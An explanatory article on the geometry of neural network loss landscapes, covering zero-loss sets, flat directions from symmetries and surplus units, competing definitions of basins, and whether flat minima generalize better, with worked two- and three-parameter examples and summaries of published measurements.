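# Loss Landscape Geometry of Neural Networks: Zero-Loss Sets, Basins and the Paths Between Them

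## What are a loss landscape, a zero-loss set and a basin?

The loss landscape of a neural network is a surface whose height at each setting of the network's parameters is the training loss. Training moves the network downhill on this surface. Large networks often have more parameters than they need to fit their training data, so the lowest part of the surface is usually a region of settings that fit the data equally well. Researchers study the shape of that region to learn where training ends up and whether that location reveals anything about how the trained network works.

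A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. If a network has n parameters, each choice of values for all of them is a point in n-dimensional space.

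The training loss measures how badly the network's outputs miss the targets in its training data. For d examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, it is usually the average L(θ) = (1/d) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), where θ is all the network's parameters, f_θ(xᵢ) is its output and ℓ is the penalty on one example. For the squared loss, the penalty is the squared difference between output and target. A network generalizes if it also does well on test data, which are examples kept out of training.

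Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient contains the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase, so each step subtracts a small multiple of it: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step takes less computation but is noisier.

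### A landscape with two parameters

A network with two parameters, a and b, is enough to show much of the geometry. It multiplies its input x by a to get the value of its one hidden unit, then multiplies that value by b, so its output is abx. If the only training example pairs the input 1 with the target 1, the squared loss is (ab − 1)². Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) use the same function, with different letters, as the simplest linear network in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*.

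At (2, 1) the output is 2 and the loss is 1. The gradient there is (2b(ab − 1), 2a(ab − 1)) = (2, 4), so one gradient descent step with learning rate 0.05 leads to (1.9, 0.8), where the loss is about 0.27. Further steps bring ab closer to 1. The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), but that point is a saddle because nearby the loss is lower where a and b have the same sign and higher where they have opposite signs.

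The zero-loss set contains every parameter setting at which the training loss is exactly zero. In this example it is the hyperbola ab = 1, which has two separate branches, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative. Every continuous path from one branch to the other crosses a = 0, where the output is 0 and the loss is 1.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. From a minimum, a short step of length s along an eigenvector raises the loss by about half the eigenvalue times s². For (ab − 1)², the Hessian has 2b² and 2a² on its diagonal and 4ab − 2 in both off-diagonal entries. On the hyperbola ab = 1, the off-diagonal entries equal 2, so the determinant is 4a²b² − 4 = 0 and one eigenvalue is 0. The other equals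 the sum of the diagonal, 2(a² + b²).

The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the direction (a, −b), which runs along the hyperbola. This is a flat direction, meaning that a small move along it leaves the loss exactly or nearly unchanged. The other eigenvector, (b, a), points straight across the curve. The curvature in that direction is 4 at (1, 1), 8.5 at (2, 1/2) and just over 200 at (10, 1/10), though the network computes the same function, f(x) = x, at all three points. A step of length 0.1 outward from (1, 1) raises the loss to about 0.021, and the same step from (2, 1/2) raises it to about 0.043. Researchers call the curvature at a solution its sharpness, and usually measure it by the largest eigenvalue or the sum of all the eigenvalues. These are equal here because the only other eigenvalue is zero.

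Real networks have far more directions, and most of them are close to flat. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review measurements on trained deep networks that consistently found a few large Hessian eigenvalues and a broad bulk near zero. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) attributes the near-zero eigenvalues to surplus parameters.

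### Symmetries and surplus parameters

The hyperbola has a flat direction because multiplying a by a nonzero number c and dividing b by c leaves their product unchanged. Such a change is a symmetry, meaning that it changes the parameters but not the network's function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes continuous symmetries, which turn one solution into a connected set of solutions, from discrete symmetries, which produce separate copies of it elsewhere. The two-parameter network has both kinds. Varying c through positive values moves a solution along its branch of the hyperbola, and setting c = −1 moves it to the other branch.

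A ReLU unit allows the same rescaling for positive c. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. Swapping hidden units in the same layer, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 orderings, which generally correspond to that many different points in parameter space, all representing the same function. Zhao and colleagues show that transformers, the architecture behind large language models, also have both kinds of symmetry.

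Symmetry explains only part of the zero-loss set, because a symmetry preserves the output on every possible input, while zero training loss requires the right output only on the training inputs. Suppose a model computes mx + k and its one training example again pairs 1 with 1. Every setting with m + k = 1 has zero training loss. For the input 2, however, the model predicts 2 if m = 1 and k = 0, but 1 if m = 0 and k = 1, so test data could distinguish these two settings.

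A network is overparameterized when its parameters outnumber the constraints imposed by its training data. In *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Cooper (2018) counts these constraints for the squared loss. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so each of the d data points contributes one equation, f_θ(xᵢ) = yᵢ, in the n parameters. If n is larger than d and solutions exist, they normally form a smooth surface, or manifold, of dimension n − d (for the hyperbola, 2 − 1 = 1).

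Counting equations does not prove that a solution exists. A network whose output is a² + b² can never produce −1, even though it has two parameters and only one equation to satisfy. Cooper therefore constructs a solution for networks with one hidden layer that is at least as wide as the number of data points. The construction requires that no two inputs are identical and that the activation function, like ReLU, is zero for negative sums and rises for positive ones. Cooper first projects the inputs onto a line on which they all land in different places, and numbers them in order. The biases are then set so that hidden unit 1 responds to every example, unit 2 to every example except the first, and so on, until the last unit responds only to the last example. This lets Cooper choose the output weights one at a time. The weight of unit 1 fits example 1, the weight of unit 2 corrects the remaining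 error on example 2 without changing the output for example 1, and each later weight does the same for its own example.

Training may still fail to find such a solution. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) trains a two-layer ReLU network to imitate another of the same type. When both networks have the same number of hidden units, zero loss is attainable, but runs can get stuck at particular nonzero losses. When the learner had one extra hidden unit, nearly all runs reached zero loss.

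### Three meanings of "basin"

Researchers also describe the landscape in terms of basins, but they use the word inconsistently. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) notes that the literature often uses it loosely for any area of relatively low loss. The word also has at least three more precise meanings, and two networks can share a basin under one but not another.

A connected basin is a separate connected piece of the region where the loss is at or below a chosen level. Sun and colleagues define a "spurious valley" as a piece of this kind that contains no global minimum. The number of connected basins depends on the level. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² has two at any level below 1, but only one at level 1, where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 join them.

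Experimenters more often mean a straight-line basin, in which the loss stays low along the straight lines between solutions. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, define the basin of a solution as the "approximately convex region of low loss around it". A convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The formal definition in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* requires a convex set on which the loss is nearly constant and outside which it rises. Experimenters consider only straight lines because curved low-loss paths join so many pairs of solutions that a test allowing them would hardly separate any solutions into different basins. For a group of models, checking the lines between pairs is not enough, according to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), since a weighted average of three models can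 have a high loss even when the loss is low along the line between every pair.

Some researchers who reverse-engineer networks to find the algorithms inside them use "basin" to mean a shared-computation basin, the set of parameter settings that produce the same internal computations up to symmetry. Two networks are in the same basin if their hidden units compute the same intermediate results, apart from reordering and rescaling. Networks that give the same answers on the training data may still be in different basins.

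On the hyperbola these definitions come apart:

| Two solutions | Same connected basin, at a level below 1? | Highest loss on the straight line between them | Same shared-computation basin? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) | Yes | 0.016 | Yes |
| (10, 1/10) and (1/10, 10) | Yes | About 600 | Yes |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | No | 1 | Yes |

In the middle row, both points lie on the same branch, so a path of zero loss connects them, but the midpoint of the straight line between them is (5.05, 5.05), where the output is about 25.5 instead of 1. Every entry in the last column is "yes" because the hidden unit's value is always a multiple of x, and rescaling or changing the sign converts any of these multiples into any other.

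Much of the disagreement about basins comes from mixing these meanings. A proof that all the low-loss settings of a very wide network form one piece does not conflict with an experiment in which the loss rises sharply halfway between two solutions, because the proof is about connected basins and the experiment is about straight-line ones. Researchers have also described a single training run both as a descent into one basin and as a passage through dozens. Those who count dozens treat every new internal mechanism as a change of basin. The separate term "basin of attraction" means the set of starting points from which training reaches a given minimum, so it depends on the training method as well as the landscape.

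### When the loss does not reach zero

Even a network with plenty of parameters may be unable to reach exactly zero loss, because some loss functions are always positive. Classification networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. With two classes this becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yz)), where y is the label, 1 or −1, and z is the output. For y = 1 the loss is about 0.31 at z = 1 and about 0.00005 at z = 10, and it is positive at every finite z. If the two-parameter network trained on this loss with z = ab and y = 1, increasing ab would always lower the loss. The loss would therefore have no minimum and would approach zero only as ab went to infinity. A classifier can thus label every training example correctly, and so have zero training error, while its training loss is still above zero.

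Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large parameters, shifts the minimum. Adding λ(a² + b²) to (ab − 1)², with λ between 0 and 1, leaves only two minima, at a = b = √(1 − λ) and a = b = −√(1 − λ). For λ = 0.01, the product ab is 0.99 at both minima, so the original loss is 0.0001. The penalty also adds slight curvature along the formerly flat direction. At each minimum, the curvature is 4λ, or 0.04, in that direction and 3.96 across the original zero-loss curve.

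Large language models do not fit their training text perfectly either. They learn to predict the next word or word fragment from the text before it, and the same opening words continue differently in different documents, so no prediction can assign a probability of 1 to every continuation. Models can also memorize only a limited amount of data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on experiments in which models memorized data until they reached capacity. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could store about 675 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the text that developers now use for training.

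The loss on unseen text also remains well above zero. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reports a log-perplexity (the same quantity as cross-entropy loss) of about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a much later model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured these losses on held-out code from its own codebase.

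In all these cases, the object of study is instead the near-zero or near-minimal set, meaning the settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the lowest attainable value. Much of the geometry stays the same, because a symmetry preserves the network's function, and therefore its loss on the data, whatever that loss is. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) gives an example in which a rotation that mixes the hidden units leaves the function unchanged. With more than one hidden unit, such rotations produce continuous sets of equal loss even when the network is too small to reach zero loss.

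## How many dimensions does the zero-loss set have, and does the number vary?

A network with n parameters and d equations to satisfy should have a zero-loss set of n − d dimensions. Cooper proved that this count is correct for almost every choice of training labels. But real labels have structure, and on structured data the dimension can be higher or lower than n − d and can differ between two solutions of the same network.

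### Cooper's theorem

The proof first combines the errors on all d training examples into one function, H. For each parameter setting θ, H(θ) is the list f_θ(x₁) − y₁, …, f_θ(x_d) − y_d. The zero-loss set is the set of solutions to H(θ) = 0.

Each training example has a behavioral gradient, gᵢ = ∇f_θ(xᵢ), the derivative of the network's output on input xᵢ with respect to all n parameters. A small step perpendicular to gᵢ leaves that output unchanged to first order. Suppose the gradients of all d training examples are linearly independent at a solution, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each example then removes one dimension from the set of solutions, so by the implicit function theorem the nearby solutions form a smooth surface of dimension n − d.

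The gradients are not always independent, and Cooper deals with this by adjusting the labels. Call a value of H exceptional if H takes it at some point where the gradients are dependent. By Sard's theorem, the exceptional values of a smooth function have zero volume in the space of possible outputs, so there are unexceptional values r = (r₁, …, r_d) arbitrarily close to zero. Cooper adds rᵢ to each label yᵢ, so that the new zero-loss set consists of the settings with H(θ) = r, and the gradients are independent at all of them. "Generically" in the theorem therefore means that the zero-loss set is a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. The proof needs a smooth activation function, so it covers ReLU only with the corner rounded off.

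None of this shows that a solution exists. The theorem allows the zero-loss set to be empty, because a value that H never takes counts as unexceptional. Cooper therefore needs the separate construction described earlier, which fits any labels if the last hidden layer has at least d units, and so still works after the small adjustment.

This count includes one scalar equation per output for each training example, so a network with ten outputs and 60,000 training images must satisfy 600,000 equations. *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) gives the general dimension of the zero-loss set as the number of parameters minus the number of outputs times the number of examples, and notes that the set may be disconnected. For fixed data and at least two hidden layers, the dimension grows with the square of the network's width.

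The theorem also determines the curvature. The second derivatives of a squared error have one part that comes from the gradient of the output and another that is multiplied by the error, so only the gradient part remains at zero loss. If G is the matrix whose columns are the behavioral gradients, the Hessian of the average loss there is (2/d)GGᵀ. Each example adds curvature only along its own gradient, so d independent gradients produce d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero ones. For (ab − 1)² the only gradient is (b, a), which again gives the single positive eigenvalue 2(a² + b²).

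### An exception with three parameters

Adding a constant to the two-parameter network makes its output abx + c. If we train it on the inputs 1 and 2 with labels y₁ and y₂, the loss is zero exactly when ab + c = y₁ and 2ab + c = y₂. Two equations in three parameters should leave one dimension. Solving them gives ab = y₂ − y₁ and c = 2y₁ − y₂. If the labels differ, the zero-loss set is a hyperbola in a plane of constant c, which is a smooth curve, consistent with the theorem.

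If both labels equal y, the solutions instead satisfy ab = 0 and c = y. They form two lines, one with a = 0 and the other with b = 0, that cross at (0, 0, y). With the parameters in the order (a, b, c), the behavioral gradients are (b, a, 1) for the input 1 and (2b, 2a, 1) for the input 2. These gradients are linearly independent everywhere on the two lines except at the crossing, where both equal (0, 0, 1).

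At the crossing, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and two zero eigenvalues, but there is no two-dimensional set of solutions. A diagonal step to (t, t, y) raises the loss to 2.5t⁴. This fourth-power growth does not show up in the second derivatives at the crossing, but it affects the volume of the low-loss region.

A small change to the labels removes the crossing. If y₂ exceeds y₁ by 0.01, the solutions satisfy ab = 0.01, and the two lines become the two branches of a hyperbola. At the point with a = b = 0.1, the Hessian now has two positive eigenvalues, about 2.09 and 0.0096. A numerical calculation that treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero would still count two flat directions instead of one, so data close to an exceptional case can look exceptional in measurements.

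Equal labels are an exception in the theorem, but they are common in practice because classification datasets give the same label to thousands of examples. They can also have a much larger effect than in this tiny network. If all d labels are equal, a network with one hidden layer can fit them with every hidden unit inactive, provided its activation function is zero for negative inputs, as with ReLU or the smooth function that Cooper uses. The hidden biases are set low enough that no unit is active on any training example, and the output bias is set to the common label. Small changes to the other n − 1 parameters leave every unit inactive, so this part of the zero-loss set has n − 1 dimensions, however many examples there are. If the hidden layer is wide enough, Cooper's construction gives another solution for the same labels where the gradients are independent and the dimension is only n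 − d.

The zero-loss set can therefore have the same dimension for almost all labels, yet have parts of different dimensions for some exceptional labels. These exceptional labels have zero volume among all possible labels, but they include many that people care about. In both examples, a smaller network could have fitted the data. Parameter settings that make the network act like a smaller one can also fill a region of positive volume in parameter space, as the inactive units show, even though the outputs they produce have zero volume in output space.

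### Discarded information and the rank of the gradients

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, tried to explain why some solutions have more flat directions than others. Hebbar begins with an upper bound on the dimension of the zero-loss set that holds whether or not the data are generic. Moving along the set changes no training output, so any direction along it must be perpendicular to every behavioral gradient. These gradients span a rank(G)-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional parameter space, so the zero-loss set has at most n − rank(G) dimensions.

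The zero-loss set can have fewer dimensions than the bound. At the crossing in the last example, the rank is 1, so the bound is 2, but the true dimension is 1. Hebbar gives an example where the dimension also falls below the generic count. The model has three parameters and two training inputs. The parameter settings that give a fixed output on one input form a sphere around (−1, 0, 0), and those for the other form a sphere around (1, 0, 0). Two such spheres usually meet in a circle, so the generic dimension is 1. Where they only touch, the gradients of the two outputs are parallel, so the bound is 2, but the solution set is a single point.

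In a linear model, the behavioral gradient for an input is the input, so the rank is the same at every parameter setting. In a deeper network, the gradients depend on the parameters, so the rank can vary. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained in a reply to Hebbar that if one solution has five more flat directions than another, five of the training examples add no constraint of their own at the first solution.

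Hebbar attributes low rank to the network discarding information that distinguishes its training inputs. If m inputs produce identical activations at some layer, the rest of the computation is the same for all of them, so their gradients agree in every later parameter and can differ only in the P earlier ones. The m gradients therefore span at most P + 1 dimensions, and at least one is redundant once m is larger than P + 1. Hebbar puts the threshold at m larger than P, which is one too low. ReLU strengthens the effect, because an inactive unit also sets the gradient of its incoming weights to zero.

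When the two labels are equal, the network abx + c can fit them with a = 0, which makes the hidden value 0 on both examples, so the output does not depend on the input. The gradients are then (b, 0, 1) and (2b, 0, 1), which are independent as long as b is not zero. The rank therefore stays at 2 even though the hidden unit carries no information. If we add a third example with input 3 and the same label, the three gradients still span only two dimensions. The solutions with a = 0 still form a line, although subtracting three equations from three parameters would predict isolated points.

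Spencer Becker-Kahn criticized the argument on several grounds. The relation between rank and dimension is a textbook fact about smooth functions, not specific to neural networks, so Becker-Kahn doubted that it would lead to anything surprising about deep learning. When the rank drops, the shape of the solution set is hard to infer from the rank alone. The dimension theorem also doesn't help when training examples outnumber parameters, which is common. And "information loss" might be little more than a new name for low rank, in which case using one to explain the other would be circular.

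The worry about circularity seems too strong if information loss means that different inputs produce the same activations. That is a separate property from a drop in rank, since on the line a = 0 with two examples, the activations coincide but the rank does not fall. But the same example shows that the two properties are only loosely linked, and Becker-Kahn's other objections still apply.

Hebbar gave up most of the claim. In the original exchange, Hebbar agreed that the Hessian is guaranteed to have the same rank as G only where the network fits its targets exactly. Hebbar later no longer believed that the precise form of the argument applied to practical networks. Hebbar thought a version about nearly dependent gradients might be salvageable but would be of doubtful value, and that the post as a whole had not held up well. There was already some evidence for this in Hebbar's own early experiments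 on very small datasets, where networks with more surplus parameters were less likely to end training at a solution with reduced rank.

### Surplus hidden units

A surplus hidden unit is a more concrete source of extra dimensions. In the equal-label example, a constant already fits the data, and the lines a = 0 and b = 0 are two ways of making the hidden unit contribute nothing. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) works out the general pattern for networks with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where wᵢ are the incoming weights and aᵢ the outgoing weights. The paper assumes that the smallest network able to reach zero loss has r units and only one solution up to reordering, so that network has r! isolated solutions, one for each ordering of its units.

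If the network gets one more unit, the new unit can copy the incoming weights of an existing unit and take over any share of its outgoing weight, or it can have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weights. With several surplus units, a group can also share incoming weights and have outgoing weights that add up to zero. Each arrangement fills an affine subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. Expanding from one unit to two gives 3 such subspaces, from two to three gives 12, and from three to four gives 60.

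The subspaces meet, so units can trade places without raising the loss. A silent unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights can change without affecting the loss until they match those of an active unit. The outgoing weight can then shift from the active unit to the silent one, which leaves the formerly active unit silent and its incoming weights free to change. Şimşek and colleagues use such moves to show that one surplus unit is enough to connect all r! formerly isolated solutions. In deeper networks, one surplus unit in every hidden layer is enough.

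These subspaces can differ in dimension. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, give an example with two hidden units, an exponential activation and two-dimensional inputs, for six parameters in total. The labels come from a target function that a single unit can compute. If both units have the target's incoming weights, their outgoing weights only need to sum to the target's, so the solutions form a line. If one unit computes the target and the other has zero outgoing weight, the second unit's two incoming weights are free, so the solutions form a plane. There are two such planes, one for each choice of which unit computes the target, and the line meets both.

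In general, suppose the network has m hidden units and k-dimensional inputs, the target needs r units, and the solution uses q different incoming weight vectors. The subspace has (m − q) + (q − r)k dimensions. This gives 1 + 0 = 1 for the line and 0 + 2 = 2 for each plane.

Cooper's count for five training examples is 6 − 5 = 1, but the planes have two dimensions however many examples there are, because every point on them computes the target on all inputs. This is consistent with the theorem, since a small enough random error in the labels would remove the planes from the zero-loss set. At typical points of the planes, the gradients span four dimensions, so the bound 6 − 4 = 2 is exact. On the line, they span at most three, so the bound is at least 3, although the set there is one-dimensional when there are five or more suitable examples.

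All of these subspaces have zero loss on any training set labeled by the target, finite or infinite. Şimşek and colleagues prove that they contain every solution when the loss averages over all possible inputs and the activation function meets a technical condition, which the standard sigmoid and softplus do not. A finite training set usually admits further solutions that agree with the target on the training inputs but differ from it elsewhere. Luo and colleagues calculated how many training examples it takes to separate the target's subspaces from these other solutions. In the six-parameter example, it takes four for the planes and five for the line. With at least that many, every zero-loss setting in a region around part of the subspace computes the target exactly, even though the network still has more parameters than equations.

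The pattern also appears in trained networks, at least when the data come from a smaller network. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks with 10 hidden units each on data generated by a network with 4. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. The researchers could classify each of the 500 hidden units as either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group whose outgoing weights canceled. Natural data do not come from a small network of known size, so researchers cannot determine the corresponding subspaces in advance and have to find the flat directions by taking measurements on a trained network.

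### Measuring flat regions in trained networks

In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) define a flat ocean as a convex region around a trained network in which the outputs on a chosen dataset stay constant, exactly or within a small tolerance. The hyperbola ab = 1 does not qualify because it curves away from its tangent line.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann record the slope of each hidden unit's activation function for each input to the trained network, then freeze those slopes while the weights change. With ReLU, a unit that is on for a given input stays on, and one that is off stays off. The output of the frozen network is a polynomial in the weight changes, so linear algebra can find spaces of changes that leave it exactly constant. They first find these spaces one layer at a time, then check that changes to several layers do not interfere. Finally, they return to the real network and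 measure how far its weights can move before its outputs change.

Within a layer, the invariant directions have three sources:

- **Unused features.** The activations that enter the layer may never vary in some directions. Weights that read only those directions can change freely.
- **Ignored changes.** A weight change may alter the layer's values in a way that the later layers cancel for every input. The simplest case is a unit that is never active.
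- **Missing combinations.** A feature may occur only on inputs for which a certain unit is off. The weight that connects them then has no effect on any example, although both the feature and the unit matter on other inputs.

The main test network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It receives each image as 256 numbers and has three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and ten outputs. Lanzillotta and Hofmann trained it on 60,000 images and analyzed it on 10,000 of them. One run gave these numbers of invariant directions after 500 passes through the training data:

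| Source | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unused features | 0 | 5,376 |
| Ignored changes | 5,418 | 6,786 |
| Missing combinations | 4,165 | 2,534 |
| Total | 9,583 | 14,696 |
| Share of the layer's 16,512 parameters | 58% | 89% |

In this run, 42 of the 128 units in the second hidden layer were inactive on all 10,000 images. Each has 129 incoming parameters, which accounts for the layer's 5,418 in the table (42 × 129). Each of the third layer's 128 units has 42 weights on the outputs of these inactive units, and these unused weights account for that layer's 5,376 (128 × 42).

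The network should have no flat directions by the generic count, because it has 67,210 parameters and 10,000 images with ten outputs each impose 100,000 equations. Since it does have flat directions, the equations must be heavily redundant, mainly because of inactive ReLU units. Hebbar had named such units as a cause of low rank, so that part of the argument is better supported than the rest.

The number of flat directions changes during training and between runs. These directions made up between 16% and 64% of the parameters in the second and third hidden layers when the networks had just reached an error of 0.1% or less on the training images, and again when the loss was close to zero. By the end of training, in three runs, they made up 58–66% of the parameters in the second layer and 89–93% in the third.

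For networks with 64 units per layer, Lanzillotta and Hofmann computed Hebbar's upper bound, n − rank(G), for the whole network. Three runs that differed only in their random seeds gave 3,221, 3,283 and 3,824. The invariant spaces that Lanzillotta and Hofmann constructed had dimensions equal to 94–95% of the bound in each run, and the rescaling symmetries of ReLU units accounted for most of the rest. So in these networks, unlike at the crossing of two lines, the bound is close to the true dimension.

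Most of these directions are also flat on new data. When the researchers added 10,000 new images to the original 10,000, 94–99% of the invariant space in the hidden layers remained. Moving along a typical flat direction in these networks therefore does not lead to a solution that fits the training set but fails on new data, although the zero-loss set can contain such solutions.

The flatness also extends over finite distances. In the width-64 example, the parameters could typically move about 300 times as far along an invariant direction as along a random one before the network's outputs changed by more than 0.001. Hidden units began switching on or off well before that point, but this had little effect on the outputs. These distances come from sampled directions, so they do not rule out other directions in which the outputs change much sooner. In preliminary experiments, networks that branched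 off from the same training run shared a large part of their invariant spaces.

All the networks with complete measurements are very small. The width-64 network has about 25,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. The trend with size is also unclear, because width and depth had opposite effects. The second hidden layer's invariant share rose from 6.7% at width 32 to 87.9% at width 256, but at width 128 it fell from 79.9% with two hidden layers to zero with five. The results also depend on the activation function. Networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in transformers, had many approximately invariant directions but none that were clearly exact.

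Lanzillotta and Hofmann could examine only parts of larger networks. In the final layers of an image transformer, which hold about 4.8 million parameters, they constructed 6,190 exactly invariant directions. Many more directions must leave the outputs unchanged to first order. One of those layers has 2.36 million parameters, and 10,000 images with 45 outputs each impose only 450,000 equations on it, so there are at least 1.9 million such directions. Nobody has measured how far the parameters could move along most of them before the outputs change.

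## How is the width of a basin measured, and do wide basins generalize better?

Counting flat directions does not measure how fast the loss rises in the other directions. Researchers call a minimum flat, or wide, if the loss stays low for some distance around it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Since the 1990s, many have expected flat minima to generalize better. This often holds when the networks being compared share their training data and most training settings. In broader comparisons, the correlation is weak or reversed. The usual measures of flatness also depend on how the parameters are scaled, although rescaling them can leave what the network computes unchanged.

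### Four measures of width

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, compare the definitions in common use:

- the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian
- the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues
- the worst nearby loss, which is the largest rise in the loss within a small ball around the minimum, usually divided by 1 plus the loss at the minimum
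- the volume of the connected basin around the minimum, at a chosen loss level

In a very small ball, the worst nearby loss depends almost entirely on the largest eigenvalue.

### Why flat minima might generalize better

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) bases its argument on how precisely the weights must be specified. If a weight lies between −4 and 4 and the network tolerates an error of 0.5 in either direction, about 3 bits are enough to specify it, because three halvings cut the range from 8 to 1. If the network tolerates an error of only 0.0005, the weight takes about 13 bits. The paper considers a box around the solution within which the outputs barely change. Up to a constant, the number of bits needed for all the weights is the negative logarithm of the box's volume. By the principle of minimum description length, a network that takes fewer bits to describe should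 generalize better, since it has less room to store chance patterns in the training data.

They also built a training method that penalizes the number of bits, and tested it on a classification task with 200 noisy examples. The lowest possible error on this task was 9.27%. Ten conventionally trained networks averaged 1.2 percentage points above that limit, and ten networks trained with the new method averaged 0.08 points above it. But the new method also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the improvement could be due to the smaller effective network as much as to flatness.

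Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a modern version of the argument. If a network has a description of K bits in a code fixed before seeing the d training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error is at most its training error plus √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2d)). For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a description of 10,000 bits guarantees that expected error exceeds training error by at most about 26 percentage points, and one of 1,000 bits by at most about 8. Specifying the weights imprecisely is one way to shorten the description, but the bound applies to any short description, and a sharp minimum can have one too, for example if its weights follow a simple pattern.

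Interest in flatness grew after Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, linked it to batch size. They trained six networks on image and speech data, using either 256 examples per step or 10% of the training set. The large batches lowered test accuracy on all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points, although training accuracy was similar in most cases. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest loss in a small box around each solution, and found the large-batch solutions 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. For one convolutional network, the larger batch reduced test accuracy from 89.2% to 87.3% and raised the sharpness score from 9 to 925. The large-batch solutions were steep in only about 5% of directions.

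Keskar and colleagues concluded that networks trained with large batches generalize worse because they reach sharp minima. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) disputed this. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later work traced the accuracy gap to large-batch training making fewer updates, and closed it by adjusting the number of updates. With suitable learning rates, batches of up to 8,192 images caused no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Because batch size affects both sharpness and accuracy, a correlation between sharpness and accuracy does not show that one causes the other.

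### The rescaling objection

Two minima can differ in measured width even though the network computes the same function at both and therefore generalizes equally well. On the hyperbola ab = 1, for example, the curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). The worst loss within a distance of 0.1 also rises, from 0.021 around the first point to about 1 around the second, because the ball around (10, 0.1) reaches (10, 0), where the output is 0.

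Dinh and colleagues show that the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units causes the same problem in larger networks. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α divides the second derivatives within the first of these layers by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². Any minimum whose Hessian is not zero therefore has an equivalent minimum with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so counting the steep directions does not solve the problem.

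Volume fails in a different way, because it can be infinite. On the hyperbola, the loss is below 0.01 wherever ab is between 0.9 and 1.1. At each value of a, this band has a height of 0.2/a, so its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. Each further tenfold increase in a adds the same area, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless one of the layers is entirely zero, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure.

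The objection shows that sharp minima do not always generalize badly. It does not show that training ever reaches such artificially sharp points, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the minima found in practice that generalized well tended to be flatter. The natural reply is to find a measure that rescaling cannot change.

### Measures that rescaling cannot change

Adaptive sharpness scales the change in each weight to the weight's size. A 1% change at (10, 0.1) moves a by 0.1 and b by 0.001, while at (1, 1) it moves both by 0.01. If both weights grow by 1%, the output becomes 1.0201 at either point. In these relative units, the largest curvature is 4 everywhere on the hyperbola. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) show that the main rescalings in modern image networks, including transformers, also leave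 the measure unchanged.

Adaptive curvature still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. One example is a model with a single weight w, output wx and logistic loss, trained on one example with input 1 and label 1. Its adaptive curvature is about 0.2 at w = 1 but only about 0.005 at w = 10, although each input gets the same class at both weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for this by dividing the outputs for each input by their standard deviation.

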